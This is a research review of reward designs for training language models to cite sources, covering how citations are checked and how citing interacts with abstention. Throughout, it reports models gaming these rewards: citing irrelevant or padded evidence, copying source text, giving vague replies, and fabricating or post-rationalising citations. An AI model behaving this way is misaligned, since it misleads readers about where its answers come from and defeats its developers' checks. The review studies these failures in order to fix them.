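Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, use a simpler remedy, a penalty on the number of citations. They trained six small models to answer questions about tables in a series of steps and to cite the cells behind each step. The reward is

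answer score + 0.3 × validity + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × parsimony

with 1 point off if the output is not in the required format. The answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. Validity is the share of cited cells that lie inside the table. Support is the average probability, according to a small classifier, that the cited cells imply the text of the step. Parsimony is 1 for a step that cites up to three cells, then falls by 0.2 for each further cell and reaches 0 at eight.

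Going from three cells to eight therefore lowers the reward by 0.2, so the extra cells are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of support by more than 0.4. The limit is arbitrary. A step that adds up ten rows needs at least ten cells and gets no points for parsimony, even if every cell is necessary.

### What happens without each part of the reward

The models first learned to imitate 1,000 worked examples from Claude Opus 4.5. After that, nearly all the cells they cited were inside the table, but the average support score was 0.22. A program had checked the examples for format but not for support, which may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.83, with scores from 0.48 for the smallest Llama model to 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B.

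Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy then retrained the two largest models with one part of the reward missing each time.

| Answer score / support / parsimony | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.576 / 0.234 / 0.888 | 0.555 / 0.288 / 0.830 |
| Full reward | 0.619 / 0.977 / 0.992 | 0.647 / 0.972 / 1.000 |
| No reward for support | 0.635 / 0.117 / 1.000 | 0.638 / 0.031 / 0.996 |
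| No reward for parsimony | 0.612 / 0.952 / 0.604 | 0.626 / 0.899 / 0.575 |
| No reward for validity | 0.605 / 0.934 / 0.993 | 0.617 / 0.938 / 1.000 |

Without the reward for support, the support score fell below its level after imitation. The models still cited a few real cells for each step, as the remaining rewards required, but the cells were rarely relevant to the text. A developer who checked only that the citations existed and were few would have seen nearly perfect results.

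Without the parsimony reward, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. Support also fell slightly because the extra cells diluted the evidence, so the classifier alone discourages over-citation a little, but not enough to prevent it. Removing the validity reward did the least harm, since the models had already learned from imitation to cite cells inside the table.

The full reward also made the outputs shorter, and some models ended up writing only one step. The shorter outputs may reflect good editing, but the support score is an average over steps, so a model can also raise it by leaving out steps that are hard to support.

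### Four ways to check a citation

Early work, such as OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), relied on human raters. WebGPT collected quotations while browsing, and raters compared pairs of its answers along with the quotations. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences. People can follow an argument that a small classifier would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they see only the passages the model has chosen. The WebGPT paper warns that a capable model could pick sources that raters find convincing rather than ones that represent the evidence fairly.

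RSAT's classifier is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. It takes little enough compute to score every step of every response. But the only evidence it receives is the values of the cited cells, joined together. For the claim that a team won 15 games, the evidence might be the team's name and "15", without the column heading that distinguishes wins from losses. The classifier may also be unreliable when a step involves counting or adding.

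The classifier used for the reward also produced the support scores in the table above, and nobody compared those scores with human judgements. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this circularity, but the two results they offer as reassurance are unconvincing. Support collapsed when they removed its reward, but a model that had learned to exploit the classifier would also lose its high score without that reward. Answers improved along with support, but Qwen's answers improved even more when support was not rewarded.

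A judge model can read longer passages and recognise partial support, but its verdict depends on its instructions. DeepRubric's judge gives full marks if "most information" in a claim has support, so a claim with one wrong detail can still get full marks. Its instructions also describe fully supported wording as "almost identical" to the source, which favours copying over explaining. A test of DR Tulu on genetic diseases used even looser instructions. When only a source's title was available, the judge counted the source as supporting the claim if the title looked relevant.

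The judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model in training. When Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3 8B, the model DR Tulu started from, the average score over four benchmarks after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. Qwen3 8B also wrote the criteria for content, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well it checks citations.

A program can check a citation without any judgement when the correct source is already known. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, hid one citation in each, and trained Qwen3 4B to find the missing paper with a scholarly search engine. The reward was 1 for that paper and 0 for any other. The model could choose only from papers it had retrieved, so it could not invent one.

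After training on 350 passages, the model chose the right paper for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68% of passages, up from 59%, and when it appeared, the model chose it 88% of the time, up from 84%. The improvement carried over to biomedical papers, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.

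This reward is hard to game, but it measures only whether the model picks the paper the author cited. The model gets no reward for a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and full reward for the author's choice even if the author cited the wrong paper. The reward also requires passages with known citations. Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose missing paper turned up in a simple search, so their results may not hold for sources that are hard to find.

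None of these checks establishes that the source is itself correct, or that the model used it to form the answer.

### Better citations and better answers

Training with these rewards produced much better citations. SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, measures citation precision and recall with a different judge from the one used to train DR Tulu.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
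|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with search, before training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepRubric after imitation | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |

The answers improved too. During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, and DeepRubric's average on three of those benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 68.3. But both models were also learning from the content criteria, which probably account for most of the improvement.

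Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward separately by continuing one training run from step 650 to step 1,300, both with and without the reward. The average score was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. The largest difference was on health questions, where the model scored 42.7 with the reward and 44.7 without it. With only one run of each kind, gaps this small could be due to chance. Both versions had trained with the citation reward for the first 650 steps, so the comparison does not test training without it from the start.

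In the main run, the reward was switched off after step 650 because it had levelled off and its many calls to the judge slowed training. It was switched back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because the citations had become worse. A developer can apparently speed up training by pausing the reward, but has to keep measuring citation quality while it is off.

RSAT shows no consistent trade-off either. Dropping the reward for support raised Qwen's answer score by 0.016 and lowered Llama's by 0.009.

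The difference between citation quality and correctness is clearer in *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which used supervised training instead of a reward. A language model's internal representation of a citation marker such as "[1]" normally carries little meaning. *C2-Cite* replaced it with an average of the representations of the words in the cited document, and trained the model to choose the document that best matches the text it is writing. The paper compared this method with others on Llama 3 8B, using tests that included QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers.

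| Method | Citation F1 on QAMPARI | Correctness on QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five documents | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Prompt with extracted snippets | 29.3 | 7.7 |
| Front (trained to prefer well-cited answers) | 27.6 | 9.5 |
| SynSciQA++ (trained on synthetic cited answers) | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| C²-Cite++ (same data, new citation markers) | 29.6 | 13.8 |

The simplest prompt had the worst citations and the most correct answers. Extracting snippets doubled the citation score but cut correctness by more than half. This may be because citation quality depends only on what the answer contains. A model that names three well-documented items out of twenty can have perfect citations but score low on correctness because it left out the other seventeen.

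Whether citation quality conflicts with correctness depends on the task. On ASQA, where the model writes one summary from several passages, C²-Cite++ had both the best citations and the most correct answers. Its average correctness over three tests was 24.3, compared with 20.7 for Front, the earlier method with the best citations.

Learning to cite can also make answers worse. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the SynSciQA++ answers, one with the citations and one without, and the responses of the version trained with citations were less correct. They suggest that citation markers disrupt patterns learned in pretraining and draw the model's attention away from the content. C²-Cite++ avoided this drop in correctness in their tests, which fits their explanation, but they did not test the explanation separately.

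## Citations that look right but prove nothing

A citation can be correctly formatted and have a working link but give the reader no evidence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that says the capital of Germany is Berlin. The model's citation for that claim can fail in three ways.

| Failure | What the model cites | How to detect it |
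|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | An atlas that does not exist | Look up the source |
| Unsupported citation | A page that says only that Berlin has the best nightlife | Read the source |
| Post-rationalised citation | A page that names the capital, although the model answered from memory | Change the source and run the model again |

A post-rationalised citation can look exactly like a genuine one, so readers can't detect it by checking the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

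### Invented sources

A model may invent a source because it cannot recall a real one. It may also have learned to do so through reward hacking, scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If graders favour answers that appear sourced but never look the sources up, an invented reference gets the same reward as a real one.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking, pre-registering the predictions and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third had a well-known source, a third had a real but rarely cited one, and a third had no correct source. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B, answered every question at four points in training: straight after pretraining and after each of three later stages.

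| Responses with a fabricated citation | Plain question | Question that asks for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models after pretraining only | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Models after further training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations raised fabrication in the further-trained models by 47.8 points relative to the pretrained ones. Longer answers do not explain the rise. When a prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of the further-trained models' responses contained fabrications, 28 points below the rate when the prompt asked for citations.

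The pretrained models hardly cited anything, so they were not more careful. OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its responses after pretraining and in 76% after its final training stage. When Naboulsi added three more models, the 47.8-point gap shrank to 41.5 points, and the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 72B behaved like the further-trained models. Its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

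Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. If models invent sources because training rewards it, fabrication should have risen most steeply on questions with a real but obscure source, because the model probably cannot recall the source but an invented one would look convincing. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after the final stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and the result was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

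Reward hacking also explains the timing of the rise poorly. Compared with after pretraining, the odds of fabricating a citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, and they did not rise further in the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so most of the rise came before a reward could have caused it directly. The model may still have learned the habit from fine-tuning examples written by other models that had been trained with rewards.

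The measurements have weaknesses too. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi alone labelled the 150 citations used to test this judge. The method caught 78% of the fabrications in that sample, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were. The judge also changed partway through the study, when the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations was almost the same. The 47.8-point gap was 33.5 points before Naboulsi corrected for false citations that an earlier check had accepted as real. The difference between the two groups of models is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

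### A scorer that counts sources without checking them

Naboulsi also built a deliberately superficial scorer to test whether it would score models that fabricate more higher than those that fabricate less. It used only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors' names and publication venues looked. Trained on the Llama-based models, it scored the final OLMo 2 model's response higher than the pretrained model's 86% of the time.

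That preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. When both responses had the same number, the preference fell to 52%, close to chance, because most of those pairs tied. The scorer therefore rewarded quantity and gave little weight to convincing detail. A real reward model could have the same flaw, but the experiment does not show that any company's reward model does.

Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models may instead be following instructions. Further training makes models more obedient, and a model that knows no suitable source can obey a request for two citations only by inventing them. This can happen even if training never rewarded fake citations. The prompt for longer answers rules out length as the cause, but not obedience.

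To find out whether models fabricate citations because of the reward or out of obedience, a developer would have to vary the reward during training. They could train three copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding the first for every citation, the second only for citations to real sources, and the third without regard to citations. If fabrication rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the cause. If it rose as much in the third, obedience would be the better explanation.

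Checking that a cited source exists, as DR Tulu's reward does, removes the incentive to invent one. This check is harder when a model cites from memory, because a real but obscure work may be missing from every index the grader can search.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search, then opened the pages the models cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. Rewarding these models for working links and relevant pages would therefore have rewarded many unsupported claims.

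Some of these failures may come from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the source may never have been meant to support.

Searching more made citations less likely to support the claims attached to them. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant more than 92% of the time.

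*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in ten search-based models that answered 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented the source or attributed something to it that it did not contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. In most of these failures, nothing in the source supported the claim.

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source suited its subject, since a personal blog may be fine for cooking but not for medicine. GPT-5 cited unsuitable types of source only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42% of the time. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources only 12% of the time, but 30% of its citations were to unsuitable types of source. Rewarding a model only for citing sources that support its claims could therefore push it towards weak sources that happen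 to support what it says.

### Support gained by copying

Rewarding support creates another shortcut, because a sentence copied from a source almost always has that source's support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of sentences in an answer that the retrieved passages support. If the support rates are s_c for copied sentences and s_a for sentences in the model's own words, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

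s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

When citations support 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the model's own, an answer with no copying scores 0.80 on average and one that is half copied scores 0.875, although the model's own sentences are equally reliable in both.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B with this reward and tested it on ASQA. In the table, an empty sentence is one that follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

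| Qwen3.5 9B on ASQA | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| GRPO | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

The support score rose in every version while the answers got worse. Adding a penalty for copying, meant to stop superficial support, made the model defer too much and decline most questions.

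One remedy gives credit only for a supported sentence that the model wrote in its own words and that adds information beyond the question. It also computes a separate GRPO advantage for each sentence. In one example, the passages supported all three sentences of an answer, but one was copied and another added nothing to the question. Ordinary GRPO gave each sentence an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gave +1.0 to the useful sentence and −1.0 to the other two. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and produced 46% more supported ones, but two judge models rated the answers overall about the same as those from before training.

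### Four words that moved a citation

Even when a sentence is original and its source supports it, the citation may be post-rationalised, meaning the model chose the source to fit what it had already decided to say. Wallat and colleagues test for this by copying a few words from the model's answer into a document that the model did not cite for them, then asking the question again. The original source is still available, so a model that cites according to meaning should still cite it.

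*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that adding a few words to an irrelevant passage can make a model cite it. When asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5 7B named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger that says so. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

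Wallat and colleagues first ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to cite documents. When the words were planted in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for a relevant document it had not cited before and 55% for one it had cited for something else. These rates may be high partly because Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the planted document without dropping the original.

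The raw rates also don't show how often the model would have cited the document without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan compared each run with a run that left the words out. In their main version, they added the words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Without the words, the model received the same input as it had originally, gave the same answer, and again did not cite the passage, so the comparison rate was zero.

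The comparison exposed a problem with another version, which planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. Counting any citation of that passage gave a rate of 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen the passage for being cited. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look alarming on its own.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The agents' reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and for R-Search also steps in its search, but never citations. All four models received the same five passages for each question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

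| Claims whose citation moved to the planted passage | NaturalQuestions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before this training | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth, which uses web text instead of Wikipedia. The test also did not let the agents choose their own searches, and they might behave differently when they can.

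*MCite-RL* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. A model trained without a citation reward still became slightly better at citing relevant evidence, though the improvement soon levelled off. But this measures only whether the cited pages support the answer, and a model can get better at finding supporting pages without using them to reach its answer.

### What the planting test measures

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, but their test measures only how often four planted words can move a citation. It can miss cases where a model answers from memory and attaches the right page, because the planted words may not move that citation. It may also wrongly count some citations as unfaithful. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the planted passage contained some of the answer's words, so citing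 it could have been a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened.

Experiments on a model's internal activity support the suspicion that matching words drive citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the model seemed to mark "Uganda" in the question as a word that had already appeared in the document. Swapping the activity at that word could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences on the citation.

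This suggests that the model can decide to cite through a process parallel to the one that forms the answer. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model formed its answers, so they could not show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one small model, mainly with single-sentence documents.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. The penalty needs no judge model, but nobody has shown that it works. A model could learn to avoid the penalty by not citing passages that end with a stray fragment, without making its other citations more faithful. Varying the position and wording of the planted words would make this shortcut harder to learn.

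### Removing the source

A more direct test of use is to remove the cited text and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this test into a reward in *SelfCite*. They measure how much the probability of a statement falls when the cited sentences are missing, and how well it holds up when the cited sentences are all the model has. Adding the two measures gives

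reward = ln(probability with only the cited text) − ln(probability without the cited text)

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the reward behaves. The statement has a probability of 50% when the model has every document.

| Situation | With only the cited text | Without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited page is the only source of the fact | 40% | 5% | 2.08 |
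| The cited page is irrelevant | 5% | 50% | −2.30 |
| The model knows the fact and cites a page that supports it | 50% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Two pages state the fact and the model cites one | 48% | 48% | 0.00 |

The reward clearly distinguishes the only source of a fact from an irrelevant page. It is close to zero for a post-rationalised citation, but also for a genuine citation when a second page contains the same fact, because the second page can replace the cited one. The model may therefore have used a source even when the reward is low.

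The reward also does not train a model to leave out a citation when it answers from memory. With no citation, the formula compares the model's probability with no documents (45%) to its probability with all of them (50%), which gives a reward of −0.11. Adding the post-rationalised citation raises the reward to 0.11.

Chuang and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten sets of citations and kept the set with the highest reward. This raised the average citation score, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 on five tests with long documents. Training the model to prefer the better citations raised the score to 77.9, and sampling again after training raised it to 79.1. The answers stayed about as correct as before.

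GPT-4o graded these citations by whether the cited text supported the statement. The results therefore show that rewarding a model for using its sources can improve support, but they don't show how much more often the model used the sources it cited.

The model could also exploit the reward by citing more text, since removing more text usually removes more evidence. The best of the ten sets tended to be slightly longer, and training on them directly lowered the HotpotQA score from 64.1 to 60.5 and nearly doubled the length of the citations. To correct for this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter, rejected sets with random nearby sentences, which raised the score to 71.5 with 2,000 training examples. With 8,000 examples, the score fell back to 64.4 and the citations were longer than in any earlier run.

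Both sets of cited sentences in each training pair accompanied the same statement, so the training taught the model only which sentences to cite. If the reward also shaped the statement, the model could copy distinctive wording from the source. The model would be very unlikely to produce that wording without the source, so copying it would earn a high reward even if the model already knew the fact.

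The removal test takes a lot of compute when an agent searches several times, because an early page can affect the answer by prompting a later search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and reruns the agent from that point. Testing every document in a run with five searches would take 50 reruns, which is feasible for a study but would add a lot of compute if done for every response in training.

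### Does the reader need the source that the model used?

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it. A corroborative source is valid no matter which model wrote the statement. The paper applies the concept of contributive sources to training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies it to the documents in a model's context.

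For a reader who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, a page that states the fact is enough evidence, whether the model read it before or after settling on its answer. People also write down things they already know and then look for a reference.

There is a stronger case for requiring a model to use the documents it cites when the reader can't easily judge them. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a passage can seem to support a claim that a specialist would reject. A model that already favours an answer may also cite the one document that agrees with it and ignore three that don't. Each citation would pass a check for whether the source supports the claim, but the reader wouldn't learn of the disagreement. Changing the cited document can expose this, because the model's answer would stay the same.

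Whether a model actually uses the sources it cites also matters for correcting mistakes. If a hospital replaces an outdated guideline in its document collection, the model's advice should change with it. A model that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice and cite the new guideline for it wherever the wording is similar.

Even when a model has used the page it cites, the page may not support the answer. The model may have misread it, in which case the citation accurately shows where the mistake came from. If the model copied the page word for word, the answer is still only as reliable as the page.

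Most training should first reward models for citing sources that exist and support the claim. The support failures that Seo and colleagues found were about 1.6 times as common as the moved citations in Khan and Bhuyan's worst case, although the models and questions differed. Readers can also check support by opening the cited page. Rewarding a model for actually using its sources is worth the extra effort when the answer has to follow particular documents, such as a hospital's current guidelines.

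## Deciding between answering, citing and abstaining

A developer can design separate rewards for abstaining and citing, but the model has to make both decisions in the same response. If it is unsure of an answer and finds no good source, it can give the answer without a citation, cite the closest page it found, or say "I don't know". Which of these it learns to do depends on the combined reward for each.

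| Outcome | Example | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a source that supports it | The Production Guild of Great Britain, with a link to its website | How much more this is worth than the bare answer |
| Correct, without support | The same name with no link or an irrelevant one | Whether to give full marks for what may be a lucky guess |
| Wrong, with a citation | "Perfect Guard Group Buy", with a link | Whether the link changes the penalty |
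| Wrong, without a citation | The same answer with no link | How large the penalty is |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Whether to give credit for listing the pages searched |

### How a citation bonus lowers the threshold

The payoffs in this part are a worked example, not the settings of a published system. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Suppose a careless grader adds a bonus b to every answer that has a citation, whether or not the answer is correct. If the model has a probability p of being correct, an answer with a citation scores on average

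p(1 + b) + (1 − p)(−λ + b) = p − λ(1 − p) + b

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better when

p > (λ − b) / (1 + λ)

Without the bonus, Chow's rule gives a threshold of λ / (1 + λ), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Adding a bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 62.5%. A model that is 65% sure then gains 0.10 on average by answering, whereas it would lose 0.40 without the bonus. Since any link earns the bonus, the developer gets more guessing but no better evidence.

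The threshold falls by b / (1 + λ), so the same bonus does more harm when the penalty is small. A bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 90% to 85% at a penalty of 9, and from 50% to 25% at a penalty of 1. If the bonus is as large as the penalty, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering everything. DR Tulu's citation reward gives 0.4 for citing retrieved pages even if they are irrelevant, so adding it to a ternary reward would have much the same effect.

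| Scheme | Answer threshold | At λ = 3 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No citation bonus | λ / (1 + λ) | 75% |
| Bonus for any answer with a citation | (λ − b) / (1 + λ) | 62.5% |
| Bonus only for a correct answer with a supporting source | λ / (1 + λ + b) | 66.7% |
| No bonus, and b off a correct answer without support | λ / (1 + λ) with a source, λ / (1 + λ − b) without | 75% with a source, 85.7% without |

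Giving the citation bonus only for correct, supported answers removes the reward for attaching a random link. The bonus still lowers the confidence threshold for answering, because a correct answer with a source now earns 1.5 points, which justifies a greater risk of being wrong. Raising the penalty for wrong answers to 4.5 points restores the threshold to 75%. Deducting points from unsupported answers, instead of adding them to supported ones, needs no such correction and makes the model more careful when it has no source.

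A developer might also penalise a wrong answer more if it has a citation, because the citation makes it look reliable. This can teach the model to leave out sources when it is less sure. Suppose a correct, supported answer gets a bonus of 0.5 and an error with a citation gets an extra penalty of 3. Citing a source then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 85.7% sure. Between 75% and 85.7%, the model's expected score is highest if it answers without citing a source, even though readers would particularly want to check those answers.

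### Rewards that combine evidence and abstention

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained search agents with a reward that penalizes unsupported answers. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the passage that states it and 0.25 if it did not, and a wrong answer earns −0.1. Abstaining earns 0 if the passage is in the collection and 1 if the researchers have deleted it. When the passage is in the collection, answering earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of being correct is above 9% for an agent that retrieved the passage, or 29% for one that did not. But an agent that has not found the passage can't be sure it is there, and a 10% chance that the researchers deleted it raises the 29% threshold to 57%, because abstaining might then earn 1.

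The agent also receives a bonus of up to 0.45 for finding the passage and the pages that lead to it. It keeps this bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus does not change the threshold for answering. A developer could treat citations the same way, by giving credit for the relevant pages the agent lists even when it abstains.

Neither the discount nor the bonus made much difference to the main results, but the penalty for wrong answers did. In comparable single runs, abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell from about 40% to 21% when the penalty was removed. The reward checks only that the agent retrieved the passage, not that the answer came from it.

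*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the model first declare whether the retrieved text is sufficient. The model earns 0.5 points for following the format and another 1 for the right declaration. If it rightly declares the text sufficient, it also earns points for quoting the key evidence and answering correctly. These extra points favour declaring the text sufficient. If they average 1, that declaration has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the text is sufficient exceeds one third. Without the extra points, the threshold would be one half.

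Systems differ in how they balance the two rewards. In AWA-RL, Zhang and colleagues gave a weight of 3 to the reward for citing all the necessary evidence, 2 to the reward for answering or abstaining, and 1 to the penalty for irrelevant citations.

### GopherCite: quote the evidence or decline

DeepMind's GopherCite, built on a model with 280 billion parameters, was an early system that did both (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). It sent the question to Google Search, read the results, and wrote an answer with a quotation from one page. The software allowed only word-for-word quotations, so the model could not invent one.

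Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show the answer was true. They also compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. GopherCite generated up to 64 answers to a question and showed the one with the highest predicted score. If that score was below a threshold, it replied "I don't know". The researchers never trained the answering model to abstain, so they could change the threshold without retraining it.

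The table converts their results to counts per 100 questions. A good answer is one that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Questions | Coverage | Good answers | Other answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| | 70% | about 63 | about 7 | 30 |
| Requests for explanations (ELI5) | 100% | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| | 70% | about 56 | about 14 | 30 |

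On the factual questions, declining removed about 13 poor answers and 17 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a poor answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. On the explanations, that ratio only needs to be about 0.6, because more of the answers were poor to begin with. These figures are rough, since each test had only about 120 questions.

Raters sometimes judged false answers to be supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, they rated 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, since few pages explicitly deny that the drink gives people wings. A grader therefore has to check correctness and support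 separately before rewarding an answer for both.

Some true answers can't be supported by a short quotation. For example, a list of US presidents' occupations would establish that none of them was ever an AI researcher, but no short quotation could. A developer who penalizes every unsupported answer will make the model less likely to give answers like this one.

### Rewarding answers that documents do not contradict

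A grader can also look for evidence against an answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 point if a second model found no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Only the grader uses the documents. The model being trained answers from memory and cites nothing.

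"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. By the usual formula, the answer threshold is therefore (1 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 100%. A model that only maximised this reward would abstain whenever it had any doubt. Training limited this tendency with a KL penalty and a rule to stop if the score on any of ten general tests fell by more than 10%.

The results for Qwen3 8B on obscure facts (PopQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA) were far from total refusal.

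| Qwen3 8B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The break-even penalty is about 0.05 on PopQA and 0.21 on GPQA, so the trade is worthwhile for almost any use. Training had not erased the model's knowledge, since it got 20.6% of PopQA right when the researchers told it to guess, compared with 20.2% before training. The trained model still gave more wrong answers than correct ones on PopQA, so at a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by never answering.

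In long answers, the model learned to leave out doubtful claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). A reward based on the share of supported claims also cut errors, but it made the answers vaguer. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with that reward, but only to 53.9 with the binary reward.

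The model can also exploit the binary reward by saying little, because a response with few claims is unlikely to contradict anything. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, one version of the model wrote very short, uninformative replies, and tripling the coefficient prevented this. A response also gets the full reward if it invents a fact that no document mentions, so this grader is least useful for claims that nobody has written about.

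### What counts as weak evidence

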